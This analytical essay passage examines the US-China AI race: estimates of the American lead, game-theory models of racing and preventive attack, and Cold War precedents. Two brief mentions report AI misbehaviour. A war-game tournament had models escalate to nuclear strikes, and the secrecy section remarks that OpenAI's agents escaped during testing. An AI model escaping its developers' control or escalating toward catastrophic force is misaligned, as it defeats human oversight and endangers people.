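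*Red Kraken* describes a CSIS cyber game that deals more directly with Chinese options. Each side placed tokens on possible targets, and a three-token advantage won the contest for that target. The American team spread its defenses between traditional infrastructure and new weaknesses created by AI. The Chinese side concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while railways and aviation kept working. CSIS compares this with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed hacking group whose access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems looked like preparation for a crisis.

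A few days' delay could matter a great deal to American forces trying to reach Taiwan, but it would matter much less to an AI company with a year's lead. The game is therefore better evidence that China would use cyberattacks in a war than that it would use them to stop American AI.

Other experiments replace human players with AI. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports on a tournament that Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers, and nearly every scenario led to nuclear escalation. The result is a good reason to be careful about letting AI advise leaders in a crisis, but it is poor evidence about how human governments would respond to an AI lead. It is also dated as evidence about AI, since much stronger models have replaced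 all three.

To measure the effect of a lead, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times and change only the length of the lead. They might give one Chinese team a rival three months ahead and another a rival two years ahead. In separate runs, they could vary whether the leader's AI was improving quickly. None of these games works that way. Even in a well-designed experiment, players who order a strike would lose nothing when the other side retaliates. Games can still reveal options that planners have missed and show how each side misreads the other, but if half the games end in war, that does not mean a real crisis would have a 50 percent chance of doing so.

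### From theft to open force

China would have many choices short of bombing California. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who is responsible. He also points out that a state has little reason not to try an attack with almost no downside, even if the chance of success is tiny. This helps explain which attacks a trailing side might try first.

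To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose delaying American AI is worth 10 to China. A covert operation with a 5 percent chance of success is worth 0.5, so it makes sense if China's expected loss, including from the risk of discovery, is below that. A missile attack with a 60 percent chance of success is worth 6, but if it also has a 1 percent chance of causing a nuclear war in which China would lose 1,000, the expected loss from that risk alone is 10.

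The ranking below is a judgment from the cases above, and assumes there is no war already under way.

| Option | Likelihood | Risk of escalation | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Very high | Low | Shortens it |
| Covert sabotage | Moderate | Low to moderate, but high if people die | Delays the leader |
| Disruptive cyberattack | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Probably brief |
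| Pressure over Taiwan's chip plants | Low for the sake of AI alone | High | Slows growth over years |
| Open force against American AI | Very low | Extreme | Potentially large |

**Theft** comes first because it lets the trailing side benefit from the leader's work. If China chose to be what Mueller calls a "fast follower", it would want to keep stealing American research, so attacking the laboratories would be counterproductive. Theft served the Soviet atomic program well. But a stolen model still needs computing power to run, so theft may help less if the lead comes mainly from having more chips.

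**Covert sabotage** becomes more attractive if theft no longer keeps China close enough. In Root's game-theory study, two rivals who interact only once sabotage each other. Real governments expect to deal with each other again, which gives them some reason for restraint. Subtle sabotage may also leave the victim unsure whether anything happened. Killing researchers would be far more dangerous, but it has precedents. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* finds that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programs. The United States and Israel have allegedly done so most often, so this too is mostly a record of strong states acting against weaker ones.

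**A disruptive cyberattack**, such as one that cuts power to several data centers, would be harder to hide and could affect hospitals and homes. China might also have to reveal access to American networks that it would rather save for a war. It would probably do this only if it thought a short delay would help it a great deal, perhaps because its own project was about to catch up.

**Pressure over Taiwan** could range from inspecting cargo ships to a full blockade. It would threaten the supply of new chips but not affect those already in American data centers. This makes it a poor response to a lead that might become decisive within weeks, but a better one to a lead that grows over several years. It would also hurt Chinese companies, which still want some of those chips. But China already has reasons for wanting Taiwan that are unrelated to AI, so a worrying American lead might add to an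 existing temptation and would not have to justify a war by itself.

An open attack on data centers in the United States would have almost no precedent, because no state has tried to stop a nuclear-armed great power from developing a technology by bombing its homeland. To attack, China would have to believe that the American lead was about to become decisive and permanent, that only an attack would prevent this, and that Washington would limit its response. The danger would be much greater if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, since attacking AI facilities would then widen the war rather than start one.

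## How large the American lead is and what each side can see

By late 2026, most estimates put the best American AI models between four and nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That lead is moderate, and probably much smaller than one that might tempt Beijing to attack American data centers. Some analysts think the gap has shrunk to weeks, but the United States has a larger lead in computing power than in models.

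### How researchers count the months

A common estimate of the American lead is about six months. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), a New York Times article, gave this figure on September 23, as President Xi Jinping was about to arrive in Washington. It attributed the estimate to Western experts in general, not to a particular study, so the figure is a rough consensus rather than a measurement.

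Researchers who measure the gap usually find an older American model that performs as well as the best new Chinese one and count the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, almost the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025, putting it seven to eight months behind. These scores are rough. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored about 145, but its margin of error ran from 140 to 153, a range that includes American models from both January and August 2025.

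The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimates how hard each test question is and how able each model is, assuming that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. A 200-point advantage triples the odds of solving a task, which would raise an even chance to about 75 percent. In the spring of 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The American model closest to DeepSeek's score was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

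Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks only at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) describes tests of models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks on company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models that were four months older. On a 32-step attack that might take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reported that the October model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on new networks with stronger defenses.

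| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The same index, for closed and open models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
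| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |

The best open models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and the best closed models are American. Comparing open with closed models is therefore a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Suppose American models improve steadily, and a Chinese company releases a model every four months that is four months behind at release. Its best model is then eight months behind just before the next release, and six months behind on average, so all three figures are correct measures of its lag. Something like this happened to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world in July on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

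Commentators who weigh all the evidence informally reach similar estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind and probably six. Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

### Why the choice of test matters

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, measures the gap as the percentage by which Chinese models trail American ones in performance, and cites public rankings such as LiveBench. The gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to about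 3 percent by October.

That looks close to parity, but converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. The percentage gap also tends to shrink as tests become too easy. If the leader answers 97 percent of questions correctly and its rival 94 percent, the gap is about 3 percent, yet the rival makes twice as many mistakes. CAISI's results for two models show how much the measured gap depends on the test.

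| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

A company can make its model look as good as the best by reporting only tests like those in the top rows. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and kept some questions private so that developers could not easily train for them. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore more trustworthy, although it describes one model in the spring of 2026.

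Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it came first in a preference-based ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), but solved only about 39 percent of a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, when the best American result was close to 90 percent. Mowshowitz adds that Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, which typically uses far more computation than similar tests of American models.

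Measures based on people's preferences may generally make the gap look small. Fortune reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index had found the gap nearly closed, using scores from Arena, where people compare models' answers.

The tests that matter most for stability are those closest to what a rival fears, so a government worried about cyberattacks should care more about Kimi K3's hacking results than about its skill at designing web pages. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested its hacking in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed 17 steps of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about half the time.

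The newest general rankings are even closer. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October. OpenAI released a stronger version the following month.

### The gap in computing power

The gap in computing power, by contrast, is large. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

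Comparing single sites exaggerates the national difference. Wang puts America's total capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack put it at about nine times. This is still arguably a wide lead. If American capacity tripled every year, a sevenfold advantage would mean that China was about 21 months behind.

China's constraint is chips rather than electricity. Wang notes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. But he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones, and he thinks the gap in computing power is still growing.

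Chinese companies have nevertheless stayed within months of the leaders, partly by designing more efficient models and partly through distillation. They have also rented American chips in data centers outside China, so counting only the chips inside the country understates what its companies can use. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A week later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

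That would still be a moderate lead. Whether it grows further depends on how much of China's recent progress relied on American chips and models, which is hard to know until the supply is cut off.

### What a month is worth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this measure is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

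If both countries follow the same curve and China is L months behind, American models can handle tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long as Chinese models can. The last column of the table shows how much a slower pace would reduce the difference.

| Lag | Ratio of task lengths | Trailing side's limit if the leader's is 27 hours | Ratio if doubling took 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours | 1.3 |
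| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 100 | 16 minutes | 11 |

When progress is faster, each month of lead means a larger gap in capability, so the gap can grow while the lead in months stays the same or shrinks. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lead fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in July 2026. If the doubling time for task length had fallen from seven months to 3.6 over the same period, the ratio of the two sides' task lengths would have risen from about 2.2 to 2.9.

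Epoch AI's index gives some evidence that this is happening. Between June 2024 and August 2025, the leading models gained about one and a half points a month. In early 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open models were four months and eight points behind, or two points for each month of lag. At the earlier pace, eight points would have meant a lag of about five and a half months. Mowshowitz makes the same observation about Kimi K3, saying that "the months are denser now" even though China is fewer months behind than before.

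The ratios are a guide to what models can do on tasks like METR's, but they don't measure military power. An army whose AI can work alone for three days is not three times as strong as one whose AI can work alone for one day. Chinese models also might not follow the American curve.

### What the estimates leave out

Nearly all these comparisons use models that companies have released, or at least shown to outside testers, but developers also have private models. Suppose the public lead is six months, American companies' private models are three months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' are one month ahead. The real lead is then eight months. If Chinese companies held their best work back for longer than American companies did, the real lead would be shorter than the public one.

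Washington can judge China's released models better than Beijing can judge America's. American researchers can test a Chinese open model without its safeguards for as long as they like, while Chinese researchers can usually study a closed American model only by sending it questions, and may not be able to use the most dangerous American models at all. Neither government can see as much of the models the other is still training.

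Distillation can also make the lead look smaller than it is, because a distilled model may do well on familiar tests and less well on new problems. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and probably less impressive in practice than on benchmarks. He also thinks it is closer to the leading models in its later training, which shapes how a model behaves, than in its initial training, which gives it most of its knowledge. If so, a single estimate of the lead in months leaves out a weakness in initial training that could take longer to fix.

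None of the estimates measures military use. A commander might prefer an older model that works reliably on a ship to a better one in a distant data center. The hacking tests come closest, but AISI's test networks had no human defenders, and its researchers didn't try to get the most out of the Chinese models. An intelligence agency that made that effort might narrow the gap.

### How each side describes the gap

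American opinion of the AI lead swung sharply in 2026. Until the summer, policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month American lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Fortune reported that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to approach America's best for at least another six months, and that Musk had suggested it might happen by early 2027.

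Within a week, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had apparently shrunk "from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" (described in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). But he also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

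By late September, the usual estimate was back to around six months. Expert opinion had moved from a moderate lead to a narrow one and back in about ten weeks. AISI's measurements were much steadier, and in December AISI concluded that the gap in hacking had "broadly held" since July. The perceived lead can evidently change much faster than the measured one, and a government that acted on expert opinion in a particular week might badly misjudge its position.

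Chinese accounts usually describe a smaller gap. In the state-run China Daily, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, called Chinese models "broadly comparable" in basic capabilities. Neither man speaks for the Chinese leadership.

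Chinese officials may also care less about this measure. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) suggests they are more concerned with spreading AI through the economy in ways the state can monitor and steer. This fits Mazarr's view that Chinese experts see the contest as gradual.

Still, they take American models seriously as a threat. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, ABC News reported. He did not estimate how far ahead the models are.

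American officials have also revealed little. After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House did not answer The Washington Post's questions about its plans, though the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the government was taking "a very close look" at China's AI development. Public statements are weak evidence of private beliefs in any case. A company that wants tighter export controls and a Chinese company looking for foreign customers both benefit from saying much the same thing, that China is close behind.

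The two governments may disagree more about whether the gap will grow or shrink than about its current size. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale and that Beijing denies it. American officials who believe the accusation should expect the lead to grow once they stop the copying, while Chinese officials who believe the denial should expect to keep catching up.

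## How uncertainty about the lead changes the answer

Neither Washington nor Beijing knows for certain how large the American lead is, how likely it is to bring victory, or what the winner would do afterwards. Each kind of uncertainty affects behavior differently. A Chinese government that knew it was six months behind might still not know whether six months mattered. Or it might be sure that the United States would win but unsure whether to fear that outcome.

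The decisiveness of a race is how reliably a small edge in capability leads to winning. The more capable side almost always wins a highly decisive race, but luck gives the weaker side a real chance when decisiveness is lower.

### Who knows what

The earlier results from *Racing to the Precipice* assume that each team knows the other's capability. The paper also considers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum. As before, taking full precautions sets a team back as much as losing one unit of capability.

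| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team can't tell whether cutting corners will win it the race. In the left-hand column, a team that reduces its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it already had an even chance of winning, and a win is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, which offsets the 0.005 gain. The team therefore takes every precaution, since it gains nothing by taking fewer.

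The order of the other two cases depends on how teams choose their safety levels. If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, e. Moving from the left column to the right halves both the lead and enmity, so the safety level and the risk stay the same. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e). Moving to the right column halves x but reduces the denominator only from 2 to 1.5, so every team takes less care. The most capable possible team takes all precautions in the left column but only two-thirds of them in the right.

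Private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge when capabilities vary widely. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes big risks only if its own is low, so a reckless team wins only when both teams are weak. With public knowledge, a reckless team can win whenever the two are close in capability, which happens more often. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give the same risk for both, 27 percent, when the maximum capability is about 1.67. Above that maximum, public knowledge is more dangerous.

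These averages combine two opposite effects. Learning the size of its lead makes the leader more cautious if the lead is wide and less cautious if it is narrow. Suppose enmity is 1 and the teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader feels strong and takes 95 percent of precautions. If it learns that its rival is just behind, it takes only 10 percent. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, learning that its rival is far behind raises the leader's precautions from 60 percent to 100 percent.

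Governments can't choose complete ignorance. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. That is much less true now that companies can measure how quickly their models improve.

### When the better side can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume a perfectly decisive race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of their model but let luck play a part. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level. A state whose performance is k better than its rival's wins with probability

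1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows, the better performer becomes certain to win. If full precautions would delay a project by a year, a three-month edge in performance is 0.25. It wins 62 percent of the time if m is 2, 82 percent if m is 6, and 92 percent if m is 10.

For two states that know they are tied, cutting safety slightly, by an amount ε, raises the chance of winning by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity and s is the safety level. The cut also makes a victory riskier, at a cost of ε/2. The two effects balance when

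s = 2/(me).

At an enmity of 1, tied states take half of all precautions if m is 4 and a fifth if m is 10. The next table extends this calculation to states with a known lead.

| Lead | Chance of disaster, m = 4 | Chance of disaster, m = 10 | Chance of disaster, perfectly decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 0 |

A longer lead reduces the risk in every column, but by much less when luck matters. Luck makes a tie safer because cutting corners does less to improve a side's chance of winning, but it makes a wide lead less safe because the trailing side, which takes few precautions, sometimes wins. People who want a wide American lead as a safety margin are therefore relying on luck having little effect on who wins.

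Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness about capabilities reduces risk. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. States that know they are close have the most to gain from cutting corners in a decisive race, so their caution also increases fastest as decisiveness falls. A state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities has less reason to change its behavior.

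The threshold of 6 applies only to that example. With the same settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a risk of about 49 percent whether knowledge is public or private. If capabilities varied more, openness would be clearly worse in such a race. In the model, openness is safer while nobody is sure what it takes to win, and this result seems the most likely to apply to AI.

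That may change as a race nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible and of how long it would take. Secrecy grew, and spending on the American project rose to 0.4 percent of national income by 1944. But the United States had entered the war in the meantime, so greater enmity may explain as much of the change as greater certainty.

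Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own care and takes fewer precautions, whatever it knows about its rival. When neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is 1, and both contribute equally to the danger, safety can fall by half. A wide lead is less reassuring in this version because the leader can't make up for a careless rival.

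### How luck can bring a trailing side into a pause

Decisiveness changes one of the earlier results on middling leads. In Roussel and colleagues' model of racing and pausing, technological uncertainty (σ) is the inverse of decisiveness (m), so the σ of 0.1 in the earlier examples means a decisiveness of 10. In those examples, with a lead of 0.3 and a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 3), the leader paused and the trailing side raced.

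| σ | Trailing side's chance of winning if both pause | Its chance if it races alone | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 18% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 32% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Doubling σ gives the trailing side a better chance of winning safely, so it has more to lose by gambling. It now pauses as well, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 2.7 percent to zero. At C = 3, a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome whatever the size of the lead. If a catastrophe seems less bad (C = 2), the trailing side still refuses to pause once the lead passes about 0.35.

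Both governments in this calculation know how decisive the race is. If they thought σ was 0.1 when it was really 0.2, the trailing side would race for no good reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger.

The calculation also assumes that both governments know how large the lead is. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the lead itself would make a pause easier too, but they haven't tested this. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest the effect would depend on what each side learned. A government that discovered it was further ahead than it thought could relax, while one that discovered that its rival was close might hurry.

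### Not knowing what the winner would do

Uncertainty about intentions can raise or lower the risk, depending on the lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the payoff from losing falls linearly as enmity rises, so if both sides think enmity is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, they behave as though it were 0.5.

With a known lead of 0.25, rivals who are unsure of each other's intentions face a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both sides learned the truth, the chance would be zero at an enmity of 0.1 and 72 percent at 0.9, or 36 percent on average, so learning about intentions reduces the risk. With a lead of 0.5, learning about intentions raises the risk. Uncertain rivals take every precaution, while rivals who learned the truth would face an average risk of 22 percent, all of it from cases where they discover that enmity is 0.9.

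The example shows why better information about intentions isn't always calming. But it doesn't follow that governments with a comfortable lead should avoid learning what their rivals want, because the model leaves out talks, in which a government that learned its rival was hostile could at least try to change the rival's mind.

### Attacking what might be there

Hidden progress creates a different problem for a government considering an attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) predicts peace when military investments are fully visible. But a state that can hide its investment may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that there is anything to destroy.

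If a conflict does 20 units of harm and domination does 100, as before, an attack that would stop a hidden American project makes sense once the trailing government thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the project exists. Suppose it initially puts the chance at one in three, and its spies find nothing. If they would have found a real project half the time, the chance falls only to 20 percent, right at the threshold for attacking. If they would have found it nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and the government can wait.

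A government that attacked when it thought a project was 20 percent likely to exist would be wrong four times out of five. If it lost only 5 by attacking, it would attack at 5 percent and be wrong 19 times out of 20. Mistakes are therefore more likely when sabotage does the attacker little harm, which is a serious drawback for deterrence schemes that rely on such sabotage. For AI, the mistake would usually be about what a project could do, since it isn't hard to hide the purpose of a large data center, even though the building itself is hard to hide.

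A government watching a rival also has to decide when to act. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that gets imperfect information about a rival's nuclear program over time. Without a deal, the state waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent. The rival may get the bomb sooner than the state expects, or the state may start a war over progress the rival never made.

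Waiting makes sense at first because the program may stall or the two sides may reach a deal. Suppose the costs are still 20 and 100, and there is a 4 percent chance each month that one of these happens. Waiting another month is then worthwhile as long as the program has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing unseen in that month. The watcher attacks late if it can tell how close the program is to finishing, but may attack early if it can't.

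According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases from earlier research and found that peacetime attacks on nuclear programs were more likely when the programs were believed to be nearly complete. For AI, this suggests that Beijing's estimate of how soon the United States will reach a decisive advantage matters more than its estimate of the current lead. A two-year lead in a technology that is still decades from being decisive would be less alarming than a six-month lead in one that is close to decisive.

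Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage the program it is meant to prevent. A plausible reason is that a government confident of getting a warning sees less need to offer a deal early. Better intelligence would still make mistaken attacks less likely, so this finding is a reason to combine intelligence with negotiations.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present strength. War is then less likely than the standard models predict, although the commitment problem can still cause it.

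The earlier example of a trailing side deciding whether to attack shows one way this could happen. In that example, attacking with an even chance of success was worth 2.5, after a conflict cost of 3. If the trailing side is certain that its chance of winning a later fight will fall to 40 percent, waiting is worth 2, so it attacks. Now suppose there is a 60 percent probability that its chance will rise to 60 percent and a 40 percent probability that it will fall to 10 percent. The average is still 40 percent, but waiting is now worth 2.8, because the trailing side can fight later if its chance rises and give in if it falls.

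Uncertainty about how the lead will change can therefore calm a trailing side, while uncertainty about what the leader is hiding can alarm it. The calming effect also depends on the trailing side learning how the lead has changed while it can still act. Secrecy prevents this, and fast progress leaves less time for it.

### Secrecy and slowing down together

Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its pacing model in which each company's new systems stay hidden for a fixed period before it deploys them. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed, eight months of undetected racing gives that company a lead equal to four months of full-speed development.

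The table shows the longest delay at which pacing still holds. It uses the profit and discount rates from the earlier example of this model.

| Risk past the safety threshold, per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing fails even without a delay |
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 20 months |
| 20% | 44 months |
| Above 30% | Any |

If companies keep models hidden for a few months, secrecy would cause a slowdown to fail only when the risk is barely large enough to justify one. When the risk is greater, the fear of starting a race is enough to stop a company from secretly breaking the slowdown, even if its rival would take more than a year to notice.

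The model probably understates how much secrecy matters between governments, because in the model a cheat can never win the race for good. A government that thought four extra months might give it a decisive advantage would be much more tempted to cheat. Hidden systems also pose no danger in the model until their developers deploy them, but OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. Outside evaluators with continuing access could reduce both problems by reporting progress before release, as long as the other side believed their reports.

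### Sputnik and the missile gap

In two well-documented Cold War cases, a government misjudged a technological lead. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and that President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority in the American program. Speed became a priority after the launch. An American attempt to launch a satellite failed in December, and the first success came in January 1958.

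The Soviet lead in the space race was only about four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the race as a case where public knowledge of a small gap made both sides hurry. They contrast it with South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. The space race fits their model well, but the shock of having been wrong probably mattered as much as the size of the gap.

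Sputnik also led Americans to overestimate the Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had announced a successful test of one in August 1957. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, traces the start of the "missile gap" controversy to an intelligence estimate that December that the Soviet missile program might be on a crash basis. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that the missiles were in mass production. The table compares the number of launchers American intelligence projected in early 1960 with the number the Soviet Union really had.

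| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force projection | Main projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The analysts were right that the missile worked, but they didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of this cumbersome first version and wait for a better one. Someone judging an AI lead could make the same mistake by seeing an impressive AI model and assuming that the rival's army will soon use it everywhere.

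Better intelligence eventually corrected the error. A memo of September 6, 1961, in U.S. State Department records gave American estimates for that summer ranging from "a few" launchers to 125. Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate since published by the State Department, cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and still put the number at about 50. Even the 10-to-25 range was at least two and a half times too high, but the estimate's forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 proved accurate.

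Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States built missiles so quickly because it wrongly thought it was far behind, and that the race might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. The figures only partly support this. The United States had about 40 missiles in 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965. The false belief may have helped start the build-up, but most of it came after American intelligence knew the United States was ahead. Soviet leaders couldn't have backed up their claims, because they didn't have the missiles. Honest disclosure might have reassured Washington, but only by revealing Soviet weakness.

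The case is also some evidence against the claim that a perceived wide lead provokes attack. For about four years, many American officials thought the Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be in a weapon that could reach American cities within half an hour. The United States responded by building more missiles. But it had a large bomber force to fall back on, and a government without one might have been more willing to attack.

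### Four ways to misjudge the lead

The table shows the likely result when one side misjudges the American lead and the other sees it correctly. The entries are judgments based on the models and cases above.

| Error | Likely effect on racing | Likely effect on attack |
|---|---|---|
| The leader overestimates its lead | It takes more care, then rushes if its rival surprises it | It sees little need to attack its rival |
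| The leader underestimates its lead | It cuts corners it could have afforded not to cut | It may sabotage a rival it wrongly thinks is about to catch up |
| The trailing side overestimates the lead | It gives up, or gambles on an unsafe system | It may attack even though it could have caught up |
| The trailing side underestimates the lead | It keeps racing and may refuse a deal | It sees little need to attack until it learns the truth |

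The situation is worst when the leader thinks it is barely ahead and the trailing side thinks it has almost lost. The leader rushes, which widens the real lead, while the trailing side considers an attack it doesn't need to make. Each side then sees the other's behavior as evidence that its own fear was justified.

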